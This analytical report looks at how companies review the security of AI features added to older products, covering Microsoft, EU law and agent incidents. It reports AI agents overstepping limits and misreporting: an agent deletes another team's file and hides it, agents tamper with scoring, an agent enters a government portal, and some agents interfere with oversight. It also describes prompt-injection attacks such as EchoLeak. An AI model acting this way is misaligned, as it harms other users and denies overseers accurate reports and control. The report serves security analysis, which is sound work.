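The platform also depends on the documents a team gives it. If these describe only the new AI panel, the model has no obvious way to detect that a service elsewhere in the company will fetch any web address. Adobe lets teams decide how often to update their threat models, so a team can add a tool to an approved assistant without reviewing the assistant again.

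Adobe doesn't report what share of its AI features had a threat model before launch. The 400 threats are hard to interpret without the number of threat models. That would average four threats per model if Adobe made 100 models, but one for every ten models if it made 4,000. Adobe also doesn't report how many real threats the platform missed.

*Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of evidence for AI tools of this kind. They range from a set of chosen examples to long-term use by real teams, with records of costs and of later incidents or maintenance. Adobe's teams use the platform in their daily work, but the company gives no record of incidents. Its account is good evidence that AI speeds up threat modeling but weak evidence that it makes Adobe's products safer.

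The evidence that AI can find flaws in finished code is much better. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, had verified at least 129,000 software flaws by October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI discovers can let an attacker run code on someone else's computer.

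AI audits of this kind could be especially helpful for retrofitted features. An AI model that can search a huge old program for bugs might also trace everything a new assistant can reach in it, a job that could take people weeks. But a search for bugs would probably miss features that work as designed, like the settings files in the IDEsaster attacks. Sprague told Zorz that AI is good at finding familiar bugs at scale but less reliable when several harmless-looking behaviors combine into an attack. She has an interest in that view because her company makes its money from human bug hunters, but EchoLeak did combine behaviors in this way.

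### Can AI models judge a design?

A security reviewer has to list what could go wrong, decide which threats matter, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a public test of this kind of judgment. It asked AI models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would have agreed 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agent tasks, did not do clearly better than guessing, and neither did any of the remaining models.

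The kinds of mistakes the models made may matter more for threat modeling than their scores. Baig and colleagues found that models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. A model with the same tendency might check whether an email assistant's design does what the design document says, and overlook what the document leaves out.

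Another weakness is a tendency to approve. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference papers whose reviewers had scored their soundness, and the models showed a persistent optimism bias. Product managers would welcome a security reviewer with that bias, but it would be of little use at a review gate.

AI has done better at other kinds of research judgment. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites analyses that rate AI above human experts at directing its own research. In the paper's own test, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

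Models may do well once someone has defined the problem but less well at choosing it, which would reconcile these results. In threat modeling, choosing the problem includes deciding how much of the old product to examine. Companies that added agents to code editors seem to have gone wrong at this step, so an AI reviewer might repeat their mistake.

The *TASTE* result applies only partly to design review. The answers counted as correct were the researchers' opinions, and no later outcome showed which proposals were better. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The final test kept only the pairs on which a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered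 opinion.

Many security claims are easier to check. For example, an engineer can test a model's warning that a service will fetch any web address. A low score on TASTE is therefore weak evidence that AI would miss a specific threat. It is more relevant to decisions that nobody can check quickly, such as whether the remaining risk is low enough to accept. HackerOne surveyed 111 security leaders in summer 2026, and only 10% of their organizations had a formal framework for who is responsible when AI gets a security decision wrong. Without such a framework, a company can't easily determine who accepted a risk that its AI reviewer approved.

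A better test would give models the original design documents for features whose flaws became public later. Testers could then count the real flaws each model predicted and the false alarms it raised. They would need to use flaws disclosed after the models were trained, since the training data of most current models probably includes accounts of EchoLeak.

### More flaws found than fixed

Faster discovery can also leave reviewers further behind. HackerOne found the number of valid reports still waiting for a fix rose 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though the average time to resolve one fell from 135 days to 62. The average may understate the delay, because it leaves out difficult flaws that no one has fixed yet. In the same survey of security leaders, 70% said confirmed flaws were arriving faster than their teams could fix them.

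HackerOne sells help with this backlog. Its figures cover flaws of all kinds that outsiders found after release, not threat modeling before launch. But where the same security team handles both vulnerability reports and threat modeling, each extra report leaves less time to review new designs, and a team that is already busy can fall weeks behind after a small increase in work.

The best-supported conclusion is that more organizations now check AI tools in some way before using them. AI has also made it much faster to draft a threat model and to find flaws in code. These figures don't show whether threat modeling has kept up with the number of AI features, because none of them includes how many features companies released. HackerOne's conflicting counts don't settle the question, since they fit either a continuing surge in AI flaws or a plateau. Black Duck's figure is the most worrying because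 it covers firms that take security seriously, and fewer than half of them reviewed even their high-risk designs.

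## What has made companies review AI features before launch?

Even companies with security programs often skip reviewing their high-risk designs, so employing people who could write a threat model doesn't ensure that an AI assistant gets one. Someone has to hold the launch until the review is done. Microsoft's leaders have tried to do this twice, in 2002 and again since 2023. Newer laws in the UK and the EU require some companies to reassess a product before they change it.

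### Microsoft's halt in 2002

In 2001, the computer worms Code Red and Nimda spread through flaws in Microsoft's server software. The following January, Bill Gates told employees in a memo to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. Microsoft then stopped new work on Windows for about two months while its engineers took security training, wrote threat models and searched old code for flaws. Two years later, it began requiring many of these practices under its Security Development Lifecycle.

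A product manager who delays her own feature for a review misses her target while her colleagues meet theirs. A halt changes her incentives because her colleagues have to wait too. The 2002 halt also covered old code, which teams adding an AI assistant tend to leave out of their reviews.

Microsoft later counted 66 vulnerabilities in Windows Vista during its first year, compared with 119 for Windows XP, a drop of 45%. Vista was the first desktop version of Windows to go through the whole Security Development Lifecycle. Slow sales may have made Vista a less attractive target, but far more researchers were hunting for flaws in 2007 than in 2001. The drop is therefore fairly good evidence that the code improved, but it doesn't establish how much threat modeling contributed, since Microsoft had also introduced automated code checks and safer programming rules.

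### The Cyber Safety Review Board's report

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had somehow obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge logins. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and outside experts, investigated. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put it off, and other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked.

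The Board traced the failure, which didn't involve an AI feature, to a familiar conflict between adding features and improving security. It told Microsoft's leaders to consider giving new features lower priority until security had improved substantially, so that the two wouldn't compete for resources. It also said Microsoft should always assess and address security risks before deploying a new feature.

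The Board couldn't fine Microsoft or order it to do anything. Its influence came from publicity, and probably from the US government being a large Microsoft customer. The Board is unlikely to check whether Microsoft followed its advice, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

Microsoft accepted all of the criticism. *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024), the company president's written testimony to Congress, described the Secure Future Initiative, a security program that Microsoft began in November 2023 and expanded after the report. Chief executive Satya Nadella told employees to "Do security" if they had to choose between it and something else, even if that sometimes meant putting it ahead of new features. Microsoft had added 1,600 security engineers that fiscal year and planned another 800 jobs. It also appointed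 deputy security chiefs to oversee its engineering teams. More staff could shorten the wait for a review if Microsoft assigned enough of them to review designs.

Microsoft didn't stop development this time. Partly for that reason, Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* disputes the company's claim that its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) is the largest security engineering effort in history. The article also points out that the initiative coincided with a "mad rush to spread AI everywhere."

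Recall was an early test of the new priority. Smith cited Microsoft's decision, announced the Friday before, to turn Recall off by default on its new AI computers as an example of security principles entering product discussions. But Microsoft made the change after outsiders had attacked the design in public, which suggests that the new priority sped up the response more than it improved the original review.

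### Security in executives' pay

Microsoft also promised to tie part of its executives' pay to security. Neowin's *Microsoft now says employees will be graded on their cybersecurity contributions* quotes Smith as saying that, from July 2024, one third of the "individual performance element" of each senior leader's bonus would depend only on that person's security work. ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* reports that the board's compensation committee would judge that work after hearing from an independent third party, which Microsoft didn't name. GovTech's *Congress Probes Microsoft on Exchange Breach, Cyber Failures* overstates the share as a third of the whole bonus.

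The amounts appear in the 2025 proxy statement, a yearly filing in which Microsoft explains executive pay to shareholders. Nadella's target pay for the year to June 2025 was about $60 million.

| Part of Nadella's pay | Target | What determines the payout |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed |
| Bonus for financial results | $5.25 million | Revenue and operating income |
| Bonus for security | $0.75 million | The board's judgment |
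| Bonus for products, customers and stakeholders | $0.75 million | The board's judgment |
| Bonus for culture | $0.75 million | The board's judgment |
| Stock | $50 million | Revenue growth, adjusted for shareholder returns |

Security therefore made up 1.25% of his target pay. Growth in Xbox content and services revenue determined 15% of the stock award, or $7.5 million, ten times the amount tied to security. The board scored his security work at 140% of target, out of a possible 200%, which earned him about $1.05 million. A score of zero would have cut his pay for that year by roughly 1% from the $96.4 million reported by Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*. His pay package fell to $90.6 million the following year, and Constantin relays a report that weaker Xbox revenue reduced his cash bonus.

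The money at stake may understate the effect, since executives also care about how the board rates them, and a serious breach could reduce the cloud revenue that determines most of the stock award. But the reasons Microsoft published for the 140% score include engineers assigned to the program, cooperation with European governments and help for rural hospitals. None of these is about how the company reviews AI features before launch. Microsoft also didn't mention EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot, which became public in the last month of the year the board was scoring.

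Another weakness of annual bonuses is that they may be paid years before a flaw comes to light. A congressman raised this problem at the hearing where Smith testified, and suggested that Microsoft should be able to take back security bonuses (GovTech). The policy Microsoft described in 2025 lets it recover pay after misconduct or a restatement of its accounts. An executive who approved a weak design in good faith would presumably keep the bonus.

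### Staff reviews and a rushed AI model

Microsoft applied a milder version to everyone else. From 2024, it required every employee to discuss security work in performance reviews. Its head of human resources wrote that this was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise", according to GeekWire. In November 2025 Microsoft loosened the requirement by removing the question about how each employee had made the company more secure. It now asks for goals, at least one of them about security, according to a Verge article that Digitpatrox reposted as *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*. Business Chief's *Why is Microsoft Rolling Back its DEI Commitments?* says security is still the only subject that all staff must address.

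The most direct evidence about an AI feature comes from the same article. In 2025 Microsoft added Grok Code Fast 1, a model from xAI, to GitHub Copilot. An unnamed Microsoft employee said the company had released it with "a rushed security review" and "a coerced and unwilling engineering team". This is one person's account, without details of what the reviewers skipped, but it describes launch pressure overriding a review more than a year after Nadella told staff to put security first.

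### What Microsoft's progress reports measure

In November 2025 the Secure Future Initiative had 28 objectives, according to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* says three had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. If there were still 28 objectives, the other ten were in none of these groups.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a post summarizing the report, states that a phishing-resistant login method protects 99.97% of the company's combinations of users and devices, and that Microsoft has removed 1.4 million unused apps. These steps make it harder to break into Microsoft, which is what the Board's investigation was about, but the figures don't measure how many AI features had a threat model before launch.

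Microsoft has built a new system of AI agents that could help with retrofitted features. It examines a cloud service's code, permissions, network and running state together to find weaknesses that appear only in combination. EchoLeak depended on such a combination. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings, so it raises few false alarms, but that figure doesn't measure how many weaknesses it misses. Microsoft also doesn't say whether teams must run it before a launch. The company reported all these results itself, and neither summary mentions an outside check.

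### Laws that require a new assessment

Three European laws can make a company reassess a product when the product changes, even if its executives would prefer not to. A fourth makes the company pay for some of the harm a bad change causes. Here is how each law would probably treat two features added to existing software.

| Law | Assistant in an email program | Chatbot in a large social network |
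|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Not covered, because email is exempt | New assessment very likely |
| EU Digital Services Act | Not covered, because private email isn't an online platform | New assessment likely |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | New assessment likely for an installed program | New assessment likely for the phone app |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Liable for deleted personal data, but probably not for leaked data | Liable for some injuries |

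The Online Safety Act requires a service to assess the risk of illegal content before making a "significant change" to its design or operation, and services that children are likely to use have a matching duty. Adding a chatbot that edits photos and posts them publicly would very likely count as a significant change, and Ofcom's open investigation of X may show how the regulator applies this duty. But the Act exempts email and many internal business tools, so it would have had little bearing on EchoLeak. Even where the Act applies, the required assessments mainly cover illegal and harmful content, so a company could comply without considering whether a stranger's message could be used to steal data.

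Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires companies to assess new functions likely to have a "critical impact", but it covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The clearest enforcement of this duty did not involve AI. In April 2024 the European Commission opened a case against TikTok for launching a scheme in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos, apparently without assessing the risks first. TikTok suspended the scheme two days later and in August promised to withdraw it from the EU permanently.

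This shows that a regulator can stop a feature quickly, and it gave every large platform a reason to do the assessment before launch. Despite the warning, X left Grok out of its published risk reports. A platform can also argue that a feature's impact isn't critical, because it makes that judgment itself before anyone else sees the feature.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring a threat model. Makers of software and connected devices must assess cybersecurity risks and use the results when they design, build and maintain their products. The law's main duties apply from December 11, 2027. They apply to products already on the market by then only after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. According to the law's introduction, new features, such as a new input element in an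 application, usually give attackers more to attack. Adding an assistant that feeds every incoming email to a model should easily qualify as a substantial modification.

The law has two gaps. Software that customers use only through a browser often falls outside it, so the same assistant might need an assessment in an installed mail program but not in webmail. *Appsec roundup* (Shostack, 2026) reports that the EU published 83 pages of guidance in summer 2026, some of it on how the law treats processing on a company's own servers. The December 2027 start date also gives companies a reason to add AI to old products before then, or to describe a later addition as minor. For most products the maker judges its own compliance, so the decision about whether an addition is minor has the same weakness as GitLab's scoring form.

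The EU's Product Liability Directive counts software and AI systems as products. From December 9, 2026, makers of newly sold products must compensate people harmed by a defect, even if the maker wasn't careless. Each EU country has to put these rules into its own law. The directive doesn't require an assessment, but liability would raise the firm's 30% share of the loss in the earlier cost example.

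However, people can claim under the directive only for injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. If the assistant deletes Alice's family emails, she may have a claim. If hidden text makes it send those emails to a stranger, she probably can't claim under the directive, though data protection law might help her. Businesses can't claim under it, so a leak like EchoLeak would add almost nothing to Microsoft's costs. The directive therefore gives companies more reason to review AI features that can delete files than those that can reveal them.

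US state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply to companies that develop the largest models, defined mainly by the computing power used to train them. A company that connects someone else's model to its email program usually hasn't trained one that large, so these laws don't require it to review the feature.

### Buyers and insurers

Large customers can demand changes that regulators haven't. The State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium license. Under pressure from the US government, Microsoft agreed to give more customers such logs at no extra cost. But Microsoft made that change after a breach, so it isn't an example of a review before launch. The best evidence on reviews is still Google's stricter rule for its cloud business, though Google may have had reasons other than customer demands.

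An insurer could charge more to cover a company that hasn't threat modeled its assistant. There is no good public evidence that insurance pricing has made any company review an AI feature.

### Paperwork or analysis?

A common objection to all these duties is that companies will fill in the forms without thinking any harder than before. Snap's first four assessments of My AI support this objection, because they repeated the same mistake in the risk rating. X's case is arguably worse, because the Digital Services Act also requires a yearly independent audit, and Grok still did not appear in the published reports.

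But the fifth version of Snap's assessment, written after the regulator had threatened to stop My AI in the UK, was a real analysis, even though the law, the company and the chatbot had not changed. TikTok also acted only after the Commission had asked for its assessment and threatened to suspend the scheme. In both cases, the duty to assess risks had little effect until an official who could stop the feature got involved, and by then people were already using it. Regulators can't read every assessment, but reading a few each year without warning would give every company some reason to write a good one.

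The liability directive may discourage companies from documenting their reviews. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A threat model that describes the exact attack and includes a signed acceptance of the risk would be very useful to the claimant. Lawyers may therefore advise engineers to write less down. That advice becomes riskier once the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, because the company must keep a documented assessment, and a court can presume a defect if the company breaks a mandatory safety rule.

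The information a form requires also matters. A company can easily write "medium" beside a risk, and an outsider would struggle to prove the rating wrong. Another engineer can check a step-by-step account of what happens to a user's message, like the one in Snap's fifth version. None of the four laws explicitly requires a list of the old features that a new assistant can read, change or trigger. A regulator could ask for one, and a tester using the product could soon find some omissions.

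## What does this predict for more capable agents?

A list of the existing features that an assistant can read, change or trigger goes out of date when something changes, and agents change often. An agent can use the permissions its user gives it and work across several products, and a new model can give it new abilities without any change to the host product's code.

### How agents change the incentives

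Suppose the company behind Alice's email program turns the assistant into an agent that can send mail and pay invoices. Alice then connects it to her employer's file storage and a supplier's ordering site. A year later, the company replaces the model with one that can finish long tasks the old one would have failed.

| Change | Size of the possible loss | Who bears it | Does it trigger a review? |
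|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can send mail and pay invoices | Grows from a misleading summary to stolen mail and money | Mostly Alice and her employer | Probably, because engineers have to write code for it |
| Alice connects other products | Grows with everything those products hold | The owners of those products and their customers as well | Often not, because Alice makes the change herself |
| The company installs a new model | Can rise or fall while the permissions stay the same | The same people, who may not know about the change | Often not, because the host product's code stays the same |

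An agent connected to n products can carry text or data from any of them to any other, so there are n × (n − 1) possible routes. Three products have 6 routes and ten have 90. Connecting an eleventh adds 20 more, although Alice may need only a click or two to do it. Many routes share the same weakness, so a reviewer wouldn't have to study each one separately. But the email company can review only its own product in depth, and the supplier may not know that an agent is using its ordering site.

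A firm won't always wait for a review just because an incident could cost more. In the earlier cost example, an incident cost $150 million and the firm bore 30% of that, or $45 million. Suppose an agent doubles the cost of an incident to $300 million, but all of the extra harm falls on other companies. The firm's share drops to 15%, so it still loses $45 million. The review is now worth $9 million to everyone affected, twice as much as before, but still only $1.35 million to the firm. The delay costs the firm $3 million, so it skips the review.

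### Incidents in 2026

Several serious incidents in 2026 involved agents, but only the first one below involved AI connected to an older product in roughly the way retrofitted features are.

On July 25, researchers at the security company Hacktron took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts through two flaws, one in OpenAI's public help forum and one in the sign-on system that the forum shared with ChatGPT. In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob explain that the accounts also gave them access to OpenAI's private code, because staff had connected their agents to it. The researchers had one employee's coding agent, Codex, propose a harmless change as proof, and then stopped. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their first report.

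The break-in at OpenAI's help forum was serious because employees used the same sign-on for the forum and for agents that could reach the company's code. Connecting the agents required no change to the forum, so nothing would have prompted its owners to review it again. OpenAI's bug bounty also excluded the forum, probably because another company, Discourse, hosts it. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 for the flaw on its own side. OpenAI had built Codex around a model, so Codex isn't a feature added to existing software, but the code was on GitHub, a much older product.

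In October, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company's investigation found that they had hijacked one of its AI tools. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that a tampered download for developers, a fake recruitment process and internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets. The fake recruitment makes employees' "vibe coding" (having AI write software from plain-language requests) too simple an explanation, though Landymore (2026) blames it in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*. The theft shows that an attacker can use a company's internal AI tool as one step toward something much more valuable. It isn't evidence about AI features that companies add to the products they sell, because the tool was for Binance's own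 staff.

The Medicare incident didn't involve a retrofitted feature either. In June, an OpenAI agent researching the cost of Australian public healthcare got into non-public areas of the government's Medicare statistics portal. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compares OpenAI's account with the Australian government's. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, but investigators had not confirmed this by late September. Neither side had found evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

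Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Some of the delay came from the government itself, judging by the emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Whoever reviewed the portal had to protect it from an agent that another organization chose to run. OpenAI could have reviewed the agent thoroughly without considering that portal.

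OpenAI has disclosed other misbehavior by its agents. In September it introduced a framework for such disclosures and published six reports (Willison, 2026), and by October 16 the total had reached 19, according to Fortune. Some concern agents that interfered with OpenAI's oversight. The 19 cases involve only OpenAI's models and agents, so they don't show how well other companies review the AI they add to older software. Calculating a rate of misbehavior would also require the number of tasks the agents carried out.

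### What agent developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for public safety information on 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. Developers disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and the index found no public information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a system card, a published report on a system's abilities and risks, that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it. According to the index's website, 13 agents have the highest levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent for only four of them.

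Staufer and colleagues recorded eight kinds of safety information for each agent, and the gaps were largest for business software.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Business (such as those from Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow) | 13 | 66% |
| Browser | 5 | 60% |
| Chat | 12 | 44% |

The business group includes many agents that companies added to older products, so it is the best available comparison for retrofitted features. Several of these agents start work without a person prompting them, for instance when an email arrives. Large customers may receive test results privately, which the index could miss because Staufer and colleagues used public information, supplemented by the few developers who replied with substantive comments. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that large customers make companies more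 careful. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, commissioned a penetration test of its agents but published neither the method nor the results. The index measures what companies disclose, and some surely test more than they publish.

Staufer and colleagues also describe how responsibility gets divided. HubSpot supplies the tools for building an agent, OpenAI supplies the model, and the customer decides what the agent does. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect the model. Each company could reasonably assume that another has threat modeled the finished agent.

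### Why a review of one model doesn't cover its replacement

Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among models from different suppliers. A customer can therefore replace the model that the developer's reviewers had in mind with one that may behave very differently.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

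The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
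| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Suppose a company threat models an agent that runs on Gemini 4 Neon and then switches to Gemini 4 Hydrogen, perhaps to save money. Both are Google models of the same generation, but Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often. Switching from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Neon would instead cut the rate by almost 90%. Either switch makes the old risk estimate wrong, even if nobody has touched the email program's code. GitLab's procedure for changing models has no step for revisiting the threat model, so it would miss both changes.

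These rates come from 25 scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, so they don't predict how often an agent will cheat inside a particular product. They also don't measure how well a model resists an attacker. The product's design can also limit the harm. If the storage system had blocked the agent from deleting other teams' files, the agent's willingness to delete them would have mattered much less. A threat model that relies on such limits will stay more accurate when the model changes than one that relies on the model behaving well.

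### Could review catch up?

Large losses can make companies more careful. In the cost example, a firm that bears 30% of the loss will wait for the review if an incident would cost more than about $333 million. The Binance theft cost almost 19 times as much, and Binance seems to be bearing most of it, since it said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by October 31. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the company has also rebuilt systems. Other companies can learn from a loss that large.

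Some companies were becoming more cautious before the theft. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys of organizations that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% let agents make some changes to live systems with only automated checks, or planned to within a year. In August, the share was 56%. Such a large drop in one month could partly reflect a different mix of respondents, and 56% is still a majority.

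Newer models also resist prompt injection better. Willison describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent ran in "auto mode", in which software decides whether to allow each action, and all 720 attempts to mislead the agent with planted instructions failed. In a separate study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. If these results hold up, the risk could fall even at companies whose reviews don't improve.

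Willison wants more independent confirmation. Even if the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, and an attacker can send thousands of emails. A few weeks later, Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. It exploited the environment the agent was working in, so it didn't need the model to obey hidden instructions. As models get better at ignoring hostile text, attackers will probably target the surrounding software instead, and in a retrofitted product most of that software is old.

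The Cyber Resilience Act will require many companies to reassess a product after a major change. AI can already draft a threat model in minutes, though it may not recognize which old parts of the product matter. The law, AI drafting and pressure from large customers could plausibly make reviews improve faster than the risk grows. They should help most when the company adds a permission itself and would bear the loss. They will probably help less when a customer connects another product or a supplier updates the model, because the company may not treat either as a change to its own software.

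### Microsoft's plan to treat models as insider risks

To deal with model updates, Microsoft's chief executive argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) that companies should treat AI models like powerful employees, who can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. He says a company should limit each model's access, log its actions, and enforce the limits with software outside the model. An authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. He adds that a model provider's assurances "do not relieve us of that responsibility".

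This approach suits retrofitted features because limits outside the model stay in place when the model changes. Nadella also wants companies to test the whole system continuously, including after "system changes", which should cover a new model. A company that followed his advice would have caught some of the problems in Copilot's design much earlier, or at least limited the damage.

But his essay sets out principles, and he doesn't say whether a failed test would block a release at Microsoft. Microsoft has postponed one limit of the kind he recommends, the control that would keep outside email away from Copilot. Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, only 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. On some business platforms, the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

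Nadella also wants companies to disclose which controls failed after an incident. Microsoft has seldom done this for Copilot, so its account of the next serious flaw will be a good test of whether the policy has changed anything.

### Five predictions

The percentages below are rough judgments.

By the end of 2027, fewer than half of the companies behind the index's 13 business agents will have published a rule that a new model requires a new security review (85% confidence). Models change often, each review delays the improvements a new model brings, and customers can't easily tell whether a review took place. The prediction is wrong if seven or more companies publish such a rule. Some companies may have private rules, but outsiders couldn't count those.

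There is a 75% chance that, by the end of 2027, a case will become public in which criminals used a flaw in one product to steal data or money from another through a connected agent. Researchers have already shown this is possible, at OpenAI and with the CoSnitch attack on Copilot, and people keep connecting more products. Willison predicted a disaster involving coding agents for 2026, and the Binance theft comes fairly close. The 75% forecast fails if researchers' demonstrations are still the only clear public examples at the end of 2027, although an unnoticed theft would wrongly count against it.

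Most agents in the next edition of the AI Agent Index will again have no published results from the developer's own safety tests (85% confidence). The share without them was 83% at the end of 2025, and a company that publishes a bad result can lose customers to one that publishes nothing. A share of 50% or less would refute this prediction, but it wouldn't show that companies were testing more, because they might have begun publishing tests they were already doing.

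At least half of the flaws in retrofitted agents that researchers describe in detail during 2027 will depend on an older feature that was working as designed (65% confidence). EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the attacks on code editors all depended on one. AI tools are also getting better at finding ordinary coding errors before attackers do, so flaws that depend on working features should make up a larger share of those that remain. The confidence is no higher than 65% because new connections often contain plain mistakes, like ServiceNow's shared key. The prediction will be wrong if most of the flaws come from such mistakes.

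By the end of 2028, no EU authority will have publicly ordered a company under the Cyber Resilience Act to change or withdraw an AI feature because the company failed to reassess its product (80%). The Act's main duties will have applied for barely a year by then, and most companies will judge their own compliance. Enforcement can also be slow. Ofcom's investigation of X has lasted almost 11 months without a finding on illegal content. An order of this kind would give other companies a strong reason to review an agent before adding it to an old product.
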